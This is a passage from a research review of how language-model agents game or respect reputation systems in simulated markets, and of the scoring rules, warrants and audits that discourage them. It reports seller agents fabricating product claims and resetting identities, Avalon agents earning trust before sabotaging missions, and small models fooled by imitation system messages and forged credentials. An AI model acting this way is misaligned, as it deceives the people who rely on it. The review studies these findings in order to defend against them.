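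Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually averaged less than one payment, out of a possible three, to the dishonest business, although Gemini averaged 1.6 in the restaurant market after reading the emergency message. Forged credentials and invented popularity worked well on two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. After reading imitation system messages, these two and GPT-4o often sent every payment to the dishonest business.

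These results concern only the agent that reads the claims. The researchers wrote the false claims themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model acting for a restaurant would invent an award. The assistants also had no public ratings to compare with the claims.

In BazaarBench, agents could look up one another's profiles, and some made false claims without being told to. A typical case would be an agent claiming two hundred five-star reviews when its profile has none. A GPT-5 judge found 274 attempts at such claims in the 30-day market run by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only 13 in the GPT-5.5 market and 10 in the GPT-5.4-mini market. When Wang and colleagues told agents to exploit others, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 23 attempts in one week, compared with 8 without that instruction. GPT-OSS-120B made none in either case.

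Almost all of the false claims reached another agent, but the judge found no case in which the other agent acted on one. Public profiles may have made the boasts useless. The count was zero in every market and under every instruction, which could also mean that the judge needed very clear evidence to link a response to a claim.

### What GPT-4o sellers planned and what they did

Lei and colleagues' TruthMarketTwin market provides the most detailed test of these strategies. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, trade for ten rounds, and everyone sees each seller's totals of good and bad ratings. The researchers repeated this five times. In the version described here, sellers offer no warrants (deposits they lose if a claim proves false), so bad ratings are the only penalty for cheating. The researchers prompt the sellers to maximize profit and tell them they may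 advertise any quality, regardless of what they produce.

In every round, the researchers also asked each seller about five exploits. Each question described a situation and offered two options. The answers did not enter the sellers' memories, so the questions could not influence later rounds.

| Situation in the question | Exploitative option | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| This is the last round, and your reputation will be deleted | Switch to low quality to maximize profit | 100% |
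| You have many bad reviews because of past fraud | Reset your identity | 63.4% |
| The market has just opened, and buyers can't see your history | Sell low quality while buyers are blind | 43.4% |
| A high reputation is crucial for long-term success | Cut prices to gain a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Delayed feedback can hide quality problems | Act dishonestly before being caught | 16.2% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that language models exploit weaknesses in reputation systems without explicit instruction. The questions are poor evidence for this, because each one describes an exploit and offers it as an option. A seller agent can choose to reset its identity when a question presents that option, even if it would never have done so unprompted.

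The exploit was also always option A, though a simple preference for A can't explain rates that range from 16.2% to 100%. The wording might explain some of the range. The exploit chosen least often was the only one described as dishonest, while the one chosen every time was described in terms of maximizing profit. Some questions also didn't fit the market. Every seller was told it had committed fraud, whether or not it had, and sellers who could not set prices were asked about cutting them. An open question, such as "What will you do this round, and why?", would have been a fairer test.

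The sellers' actions are better evidence. In the results reported with the questions, 26.2% of the products they listed were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality. Another table in the paper shows about 46 such products among 357 sold per run, or 13%. The two figures can't describe the same runs, because the paper also reports that every listed product was sold. By either figure, the sellers cheated regularly but were honest most of the time.

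The sellers also used, about 10.6 times per run or roughly once per seller, a function that refreshed their reputation. The list of available actions included this function and explained what it did, so the sellers did not have to discover it.

The unanimous plan to cheat in the last round does not match what happened. Together, the ten sellers made an average of at least 13 high-quality products in every round. Each seller could afford only four, so on average more than three sellers must still have made good products in the last round. The sellers' written reasoning involved deception more often in rounds 8 to 10, so the approaching end may have had some effect.

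Low-quality production peaked at about 48 products in the first round, then stayed between 10 and 13. Lei and colleagues attribute the peak to exploration, and some of these products had honest labels, though the pattern also fits the idea that sellers cheat before ratings appear. The sellers did not build goodwill at a loss by selling good products at the low-quality price, since the paper's sales figures rule out any such sales.

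A bad rating had no real consequences in this market because prices were fixed and buyers had enough money to buy everything. A seller that cared only about profit should have cheated in every round. Ten such sellers would have earned $5,400 per run, and ten sellers that made only good products and labelled them honestly would have earned $1,600. The actual sellers mixed honesty with cheating and earned $1,234, less than either group would have.

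The sellers didn't know that ratings were worthless, because they had been told in their prompts that a higher rating might attract more buyers. Their restraint could have come from believing that ratings mattered or from a general reluctance to deceive. To separate these explanations, the researchers could run the same market without ratings and see whether deception increases.

Lei and colleagues also tried to provoke cheating by posting messages about higher platform fees, a price war or a large loan payment due in a week. Only about 2% of sales were deceptive in these runs, far fewer than in the runs without the messages. But sellers could talk to one another only in the runs with messages, so the lower rate doesn't show that financial pressure makes agents honest.

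### Earning trust in Avalon

A reputation can also give an agent influence, as in the hidden-role game Avalon. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are secretly evil. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission, and everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it. If the team is approved, each member secretly chooses success or failure, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. The good side needs three successful missions out of five, so evil players have to get onto teams to sabotage missions. If the good side succeeds, evil can still win by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil.

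In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games with agents based on GPT-5.1. The agents never saw a trust score, but in most of the games they remembered earlier games. At the end of each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote a short observation about every other player, which they could read in later games.

Ellawela measured reputation by counting words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the observations from the first 20 of 50 games with the same five players. In the remaining games, the two most praised players, Alice and Diana, received 150 team places, 45.6% more than the 103 received by the two least praised, Bob and Eve. The difference was 38% when places that leaders gave themselves were excluded.

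The result is a correlation based on four players. The agents did use their memories, referring to past games 105 times in their discussions. But the names stayed the same throughout, so the model may have favored the name Alice. How often a player was praised also depended partly on which roles it happened to draw. The observations described Alice as "straightforward" 28 times after games in which Alice was good, but only once after a game in which Alice was evil. A player that drew more good roles at the start would have gained a better reputation.

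The game assigned roles at random each time, so a player's good record was no evidence of whether they were evil in the current game. It could only help others recognise how that player usually behaved in each role. Some agents noticed the danger of relying on past games, including Bob, who warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

Evil players sometimes earned trust by letting early missions succeed, then sabotaged later ones. In a separate set of 18 games, Ellawela varied how much the model reasoned before each decision. Evil players did this in 9 of the 12 games with medium or high reasoning and in none of the 6 with low reasoning. In the other five-player games, all with low reasoning, they did it in 27 of 76.

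If the games were independent, a difference as large as that between 9 in 12 and 27 in 76 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, but players carried memories from one game to the next, so the games were not fully independent. We also can't tell how much of this was a plan to gain trust. Sabotaging the first mission immediately makes both of its team members suspects, so a cautious evil player would let it succeed anyway. The prompts also reminded evil players to deceive the others "while appearing trustworthy". The games therefore show that GPT-5.1 can use this strategy when its role calls for deception, but not that it would do so in an ordinary job.

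Memory may have helped the good side more than the evil side. In matched sets of 60 games with five to ten players, evil won 80% without memory and 67% with it, though the difference could be due to chance.

### An agent that asked for less trust

In all these cases, an agent gains from being trusted more. Ho Yiing Chen reported a possible exception in 2026, from a long-running system in which agents mention numerical trust values in conversation. One agent, clawtrix, told another not to trust it too much. Clawtrix pointed out a contradiction in what the other agent had said about trusting it, admitted its own uncertainty, and suggested that they observe the situation together rather than have the other agent commit itself.

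An earlier preprint by Chen, *Emergent Epistemic Norms in a Multi-Agent LLM Substrate* (2026), describes the same system. Ten Mandarin-speaking agents discuss tactics against a "raid boss", a computer-controlled opponent that does not run on a language model. Over three hours, some agents cited their own numerical track records to support their arguments. This is an ordinary way to use a good score, which makes the request for less trust more surprising.

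The simplest reading is that clawtrix was being candid when it asked for less trust. If its trust value was higher than its knowledge justified, the request would have helped the other agent. Clawtrix also used a phrase of the form "I thought X, turns out Y" nine times, which suggests that it was willing to admit mistakes, or at least to sound as if it was.

The request could also have been strategic modesty. In TruthMarketTwin, buyers give a good rating if a product is at least as good as advertised, so a seller can protect its rating by promising less. Similarly, an agent that lowers expectations before a risky decision may lose less standing if the decision goes badly, and others may trust it more for the warning.

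A third possibility is that clawtrix imitated human conversation. People often play down their abilities out of politeness, and a model trained on their writing may reproduce the habit without any view of its own reliability. Clawtrix's sentence alone therefore can't establish the more ambitious interpretation Chen proposes, third-order theory of mind, in which an agent reasons about what another agent believes about the first agent's state of mind.

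The evidence is too limited to choose between these readings. It comes from 17 minutes of conversation in one system, and the person who interpreted it also operates the system. Chen excluded automatically inserted messages from the analysis in the earlier preprint, but an operator's choices about prompts and displayed values can still shape what agents say. Chen calls the observation preliminary and suggests replicating it and removing parts of the system to see which matter.

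One such test would assign the displayed trust values at random and vary whether others will rate the outcome. A candid agent should ask for less trust mainly when its displayed value exceeds its real accuracy, while a strategic agent should do so mainly when others will rate the outcome, and stop when nobody will. If an agent asks equally often in all of these conditions, imitation is the most likely explanation.

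## Scoring rules and penalties that discourage gaming

Few agents will do as clawtrix did and ask for less trust than they could get, so platforms need rules that remove the benefit of gaming. Some rules change how bad conduct affects a score, and others penalize an agent directly for a false claim, whatever its score.

### A penalty based on complaints

A platform that can't check sellers' claims may still see how many buyers complain. Yang and colleagues designed CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty) for this situation. Each seller has a score *r* between 0 and 1, which it sees as a rating out of five stars. After every round of sales, the platform calculates

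next score = *r* + ρ(1 − *r*) − penalty

and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The recovery rate ρ is the fraction of the gap between the score and 1 that closes in a round without a penalty.

The obvious penalty is a constant *c* times the complaint rate *D*. But some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. If a share *p* of an honest seller's buyers do so, its score stops changing when recovery equals the penalty, ρ(1 − *r*) = *cp*, so it settles at

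*r* = 1 − *cp*/ρ.

With *c* = 0.5, *p* = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, an honest seller ends up with a score of 0.75, or 3.75 stars. If the platform raised *c* to 2 to deter lying, the honest seller's score would fall to 0.

A flat penalty also favours trusted sellers if, as Yang and colleagues assume, a trusted seller's lies draw fewer complaints. CARP's penalty tries to fix both problems:

penalty = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

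Complaints up to the tolerance τ carry no penalty for the seller. Yang and colleagues set τ at 0.075, which is 1.5 times a false-complaint rate of 0.05, so an honest seller who receives only the usual mistaken complaints recovers to a full score. They set λ at about 3.6, so the penalty for the same excess of complaints is about 4.6 times as large for a seller with a score of 1 as for a seller with a score of 0.

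Suppose a seller misleads all its buyers, and 92% of them complain if its score is 0 but only 20% if its score is 1. A flat penalty would be 4.6 times as large for the low-scoring seller. Under CARP, the penalties are 0.845*c* and 0.575*c*, a ratio of only about 1.5. Some difference remains because the tolerance offsets a larger share of the complaints against the high-scoring seller.

The tolerance reliably protects honest sellers only if they have many buyers. With 40 buyers per round and a false-complaint rate of 5%, chance alone would push an honest seller above the tolerance in about 14% of rounds. With 400 buyers, this would happen in about 1% of rounds.

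Punishing high scorers more also makes slander against them more effective. If a rival's fake complaints raise an honest seller's complaint rate to 0.15, the seller loses 0.17 in a single round (with *c* = 0.5) if its score was 1, almost a full star, but only 0.06 if its score was 0.2. Yang and colleagues leave colluding sellers to future work.

CARP also assumes that nearly honest sellers are the largest group, because the platform estimates the false-complaint rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints. If most sellers lie, even those with few complaints may be liars, and the tolerance will be too generous. The value of λ depends on how much scrutiny buyers give up as they come to trust a seller. Yang and colleagues assumed a figure for this, because the platform can't estimate it from complaints without knowing which misled buyers stayed silent.

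### How CARP performed

Yang and colleagues built their test markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash played the sellers. Each seller saw some of its product's true features and could claim others in its listing. The fabrication rate is the share of these added claims that were false.

Asking sellers to be honest did not work well. Under competitive pressure, those with an honesty instruction had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%. (The abstract refers to a majority of listings, but the paper defines the rate by claims.) However, one prompt also gave sellers the sole objective of beating competitors on attractiveness, and another included an instruction to ignore generic disclaimers. The result shows that an honesty instruction can fail when other instructions conflict with it, but not that these models would lie in any competitive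 market.

Yang and colleagues tried six wordings, and only a warning about complaints and lost reputation made a substantial difference. Under the first kind of pressure, the warning reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini, but the rate stayed at 72% for Llama and 81% for Gemma.

False claims also attracted buyers. When the same four models acted as shoppers, they chose a listing with one invented feature over the honest version at least 80% of the time. They could not check the features, so preferring the longer list was understandable.

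Yang and colleagues then compared CARP with other rules by adding the share of buyers misled by false claims to the share of sales that honest sellers lost. CARP had the lowest total with all four models. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96% under the beta formula, 91% under a strong flat penalty, and 89% under CARP without its tolerance. CARP's result for honest sellers is unsurprising, since the researchers set the tolerance above the rate of mistaken complaints. The benefit to buyers is harder to attribute to CARP alone, because the sellers in this comparison also received a reminder, described below, that made them more honest.

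A tolerance invites sellers to lie just enough to stay within it. If misled buyers complain with probability *d*, a seller can mislead a share

(τ − *p*)/(*d* − *p*)

of its buyers without a penalty. With *d* = 0.3 and the values above, that share is 10%. Yang and colleagues give a similar figure of 8.8% for this case, and 2.3% with the complaint rates they normally used.

Models told to use this strategy were bad at it. They knew that a tolerance existed but not how large it was, and 47% to 77% of their added claims were false. Their scores fell sharply, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A newer model might find the limit more accurately. That would help buyers here, because a liar's best strategy involves far fewer lies than these models told.

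### Whether sellers respond to a falling score

A low score protects buyers even if the seller never changes, because it reduces the seller's sales. Yang and colleagues also wanted to know whether sellers would become more honest to protect those sales. They wrote a short reminder, SPARC (Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction), that the seller's last change to the listing was hurting its score and sales. They added it to the seller's prompt only after the seller's score had fallen. The reminder ended with "Reverse that specific change this round" and did not mention honesty. A second version stayed in the prompt after the first fall and warned the seller not to make the change again.

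The sellers' prompts explained that sales depended on the star rating, but not that false claims lowered it. The experiment had four arms, each lasting six rounds:

| Arm | Do false claims lower the score? | Note to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Placebo |
| C | Yes | Placebo |
| D | Yes | SPARC |

The placebo was a note of similar length that asked the seller to review the organization and wording of its listing. Sellers in arms B and C received it in the same rounds that their counterparts in arm D received SPARC, so neither the extra text nor its timing could explain a difference between the arms.

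The placebo changed fabrication by at most 4 percentage points. The penalty alone also made almost no difference, even though sellers in arm C could see their stars and sales fall. But in arm D, with the lasting version of SPARC, fabrication was lower than in arm B by 57 points (95% confidence interval 54 to 60) for Gemma and 62 points (58 to 66) for Llama, the two open models. The differences were smaller for GPT-4.1 mini, at 17 points (13 to 21), and Gemini, at 34 points (30 to 38), which had fabricated less to begin with.

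This is one of the few experiments to vary an agent's own visible score. Seeing the score fall had almost no effect by itself, though six rounds may have been too few for sellers to work out why it was falling. The reminder also had to last, because with the first version of SPARC, sellers went back to making false claims once their scores recovered, and then lost reputation again.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest rather than obedience. The experiment only partly supports this, because SPARC gives sellers a note telling them what to do. Another arm could have given sellers the same note when their scores had not fallen, to test whether they would still follow it. Yang and colleagues mention that a note shown in every round made sellers honest even when lying carried no penalty, which suggests that the wording may account for much of the effect.

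They also tested a prompt that stated the reputation rule in every round: false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer sales. They write in the introduction that this did not produce self-correcting reasoning, but in their results it often did. In 27% to 69% of explanations, sellers blamed a loss on a false claim and proposed removing it, yet about half of the added claims were still false. With SPARC, sellers reasoned this way in 62% to 80% of explanations, and only 6% to 31% of added claims were false. Stating the rule changed sellers' explanations more than their conduct, while SPARC's reminder after a real loss changed both. The difference in explanations is less informative than the difference in conduct, because SPARC gave sellers much of the reasoning the researchers were looking for.

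A platform could send such reminders to sellers, but an operator that profits from false claims could delete them before its model reads them.

### Warrants

A warrant makes a false claim costly without relying on reputation. In TruthMarketTwin, the GPT-4o market of Lei and colleagues, sellers could attach a warrant to any listing, and buyers could see it before they bought. A buyer who received a worse product than advertised could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the seller's deposit. The seller's profit on each product was

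price of advertised quality − cost of true quality − δ × deposit,

where δ is 1 after a successful challenge and 0 otherwise.

A low-quality product costs $2 to make and sells for $8 if the seller advertises it as high-quality. If the buyer challenges that lie, the seller loses an $8 deposit and ends up with 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2. An unchallenged lie earns $6, while honestly selling a high-quality product, which costs $4 to make, earns $4. The deceived buyer has a good reason to challenge, because doing so leaves it $3 ahead instead of $4 behind.

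If buyers challenge lies with probability *q*, a warranted lie earns $(6 − 8*q*) on average. Lei and colleagues note that this is less than the $4 from an honest sale when *q* is above one quarter. But that comparison is per product, and a seller can afford nine low-quality products but only four high-quality ones. If deposits don't use up the budget, honesty is more profitable only when 9 × (6 − 8*q*) is less than the $16 from four honest sales, so buyers would have to challenge more than about 53% of lies.

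The table shows averages over five runs, without and with warrants. Buyers' benefit is what the products were worth to them minus what they paid. The last three rows are from the runs with messages about financial pressure. They aren't comparable with the first because sellers in those runs could also talk to one another.

| Market | Deceptive sales | Sellers' profit | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
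| No pressure | 45.8 → 14.0 | $1,234 → $1,625 | $776 → $1,485 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 → 0.0 | $1,506 → $1,584 | $1,432 → $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 → 8.0 | $1,449 → $1,530 | $1,351 → $1,450 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 → 1.0 | $1,543 → $1,575 | $1,447 → $1,565 |

Without pressure, warrants reduced deception from 13% of sales to 3%. They nearly eliminated it in the markets with higher fees or a loan payment, but had little or no effect in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war weakens warrants by squeezing profit margins. But prices and costs were fixed in their market, so only the message could have changed the sellers' behaviour.

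Warrants seem to have reduced deception without anyone losing a deposit. Wherever lies remained, sellers' total profit from them was exactly $6 per lie, which is the profit from an unchallenged lie, and the buyers' totals include no compensation. This means either sellers attached no warrants to these products or buyers didn't challenge the warrants. A seller that wanted to lie had good reason to leave out the warrant, since buyers in this market bought everything.

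Describing the penalty in the prompt may therefore have been enough to change sellers' behavior, unlike describing the reputation rule in Yang and colleagues' experiment. This may be because a warrant ties the penalty to a single claim, whereas a seller under CARP has to connect a false claim to complaints, a lower score and then lost sales. The models and prompts also differ, so other explanations are possible.

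Most of the gain in welfare came from sellers making more good products. An honest high-quality sale benefits the buyer and seller by $8 in total, while a lie benefits them by $2, since the seller gains $6 and the buyer loses $4. Without pressure, warrants raised the number of honest high-quality sales from 216 to about 365 per run, which added about $1,190. The total gain was about $1,100 because sellers made slightly fewer sales of other kinds. Sellers with warrants also spent about 92% of their budgets, compared with 64% for those without. It isn't clear why warrants made them produce more.

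Because the penalty applies to the sale itself, a warrant can deter an agent from lying even in the last round or just before it changes its name. But someone must be able to check the claim easily. A buyer can tell whether a cake arrived but not whether its flour was organic, and CARP is better suited to claims that buyers can't check. The deposit must also increase with the amount an agent could gain by lying. If the florist's agent could steal $2,000 of wedding cakes and had an 80% chance of losing its deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $2,500. A small, honest florist might not be able to set aside that much money.

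### Other measures

Platforms can also change which evidence enters a score and how much of it the reading agent sees.

| Measure | What it discourages | Main cost | Tests on language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly or verified identities | Dropping a bad record, creating fake raters | Harder entry for honest newcomers, less privacy | No known test of the cost's effect |
| Weighting raters | Praise from fake accounts | Newcomers have little influence | Simulated attacks on real agent payment data |
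| Task-specific scores | Using a record in one task to win another | Less evidence behind each score | Analysis of past results, but no agent read the scores |
| Showing the number of ratings | Passing off one rating as a long record | Fake ratings also raise the number | Shown in TruthMarketTwin, but not varied |
| Expiry | Relying on old good ratings | Old fraud disappears too | Yes, with recent complaints weighted more |
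| Random audits | Lies that buyers don't notice | Someone has to check the truth | Partly, with random test questions |

The cost of a new identity matters because an agent that cheats may be able to return under another name. According to *Tempting the Agent* (2026), the cheating agent keeps what others have entrusted to it, but loses its reputation and has to pay for a new identity. Suppose the florist's agent can steal $2,000 of cakes, its reputation is worth $600 in future business, and a new identity costs $5. It gains $1,395 by cheating. Charging $1,400 for an identity would remove the temptation, but would also keep out honest newcomers.

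The bakery could instead entrust the florist's agent with less. The *AgentValve* protocol limits how much clients can lose to a seller with a faked reputation. These limits are especially important if clients pay more to sellers with higher scores, because an attacker can then keep raising its score to get larger payments.

Another option is to verify who owns each agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each person at most one basic credential and tying all of that person's agents to it. A platform could then ignore a hundred endorsements from one owner's agents. People might still rent out their credentials, and verification could make it harder to use an agent anonymously.

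Manipulation can be cheap without such controls. On the three blockchains Xiong and colleagues studied, the median cost of moving an agent's ERC-8004 score across a threshold of 90 was between $0.0027 and $0.055. They also traced who first funded each reviewer's account and flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups. Shared funding is only indirect evidence, because unrelated people may have received their first money from the same service. If the flags are right, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base have no genuine ratings.

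Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring raters to prove that they dealt with the agent, for instance by showing a payment. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made any payment of the relevant kind, so this rule would exclude nearly all existing ratings. It may also add little to the cost of fraud, because a seller could pay itself through a second account and lose only the fees.

Weighting raters makes self-payment less useful. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates a provider's rating from the payments that connect it to a buyer's trusted network. One of its methods, maximum flow, treats payments like pipes of different widths. A thousand fake buyers can pay one another as much as they like, but the payments connecting them to the buyer's network limit their influence. Honest new businesses also have weak connections to that network, so the method puts them at a disadvantage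 too.

In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings seen by 813 buyers cost 20% of those buyers' total spending. Manipulating these ratings was about 23 times as hard as manipulating ratings from a standard rule based on similarities between buyers. But the data covered 66 million payments worth only $6.1 million, or about 9 cents each, so an attack could still cost little in dollars.

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) cites a 2005 proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no symmetric reputation function can fully prevent manipulation through fake identities. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on which agents gave them. EigenTrust and *Anduin* avoid this symmetry by starting from particular trusted agents.

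Xia and Wang studied task-specific scores. They analysed the results of 14 agents, built from four older models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on 168 tasks involving seven apps. The agent with the best overall record had an average score of 0.743. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 0.784. However, Xia and Wang used the same results to choose the best agents and to measure the gain, so some of the gain is probably luck. With only about 24 results per agent and app, the agent with the best record on an app will often be worse than that record suggests. The gain was 0.06 to 0.09 in subsets with 9 to 12 results per agent and app, but only 0.01 in a larger set with about 48. Xia and Wang attribute this variation mainly to how closely the skills are related, but luck would also produce larger gains where there are fewer results.

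When a system has little evidence about a task, it can use results from related tasks, but this gives agents another way to game their scores. In a simulated attack, an agent had a perfect record at taking notes but had never done a phone task. The system weighted note-taking results a tenth as much as phone results. Since the agent had no phone results, a single success at taking notes still gave it a perfect phone score, (0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1) = 1, and the system sent it the phone tasks. The imaginary ratings in the beta formula would have limited the score to 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52.

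Xia and Wang's solution was to stop borrowing for any agent that had never attempted the task. An agent could get around this by failing one phone task, but it then needed 64 successful note-taking tasks to win phone work. Those successes raised its phone score to 6.4/7.4, or about 0.86. After two failures, even 64 successes were not enough.

Showing the number of ratings would alert a reader to such thin records, but it doesn't help much if ratings are cheap. On a scale from 0 to 100, an attacker who wants to raise the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *t* needs

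*n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

new ratings of 100. If an agent has 1,000 ratings that average 80, another 1,000 will raise the average to 90. At the median price on Base, these would cost about $2.70, and the larger number of ratings would make the false average look more reliable.

The number of independent raters would be more informative than the number of ratings, since Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer who had rated the same agent 1,181 times. The ERC-8004 registry also accepts values far outside any normal scale, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent's average, based on 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to 0. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the range of ratings and each reviewer's influence. They also suggest using the median, because an attacker would need about half of all ratings to control it fully. They have not tested these changes.

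Expiry prevents an agent from relying on old successes, but it also helps a cheat recover. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bad rating loses nine tenths of its weight after 22 newer ones, so an agent can remove most of a large fraud's effect on its score with a few weeks of small, honest jobs. The recency-weighted rule in Yang and colleagues' comparison had this weakness, and CARP has a milder form of it. With a recovery rate of 0.1, a score of 0.5 rises to 0.73 after six rounds without a penalty, even if the seller has done nothing to earn the increase.

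Random audits can detect lies that buyers miss, but rare audits need large fines. In TruthMarketTwin, a seller earns $2 more by lying than by making an honest high-quality sale. If the platform audits 5% of sales, the fine has to be more than $40 to deter lying, which is five times the price of the product. An agent with a disposable identity might never pay it, so audits work best alongside deposits or verified owners.

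Abedini and colleagues used random test questions, which were a kind of audit, but their attacker followed fixed instructions, so the experiment could not show whether the prospect of an audit would deter it. For CARP, even a few audits without fines could be valuable, because they would show how often buyers fail to report a trusted seller's lies.
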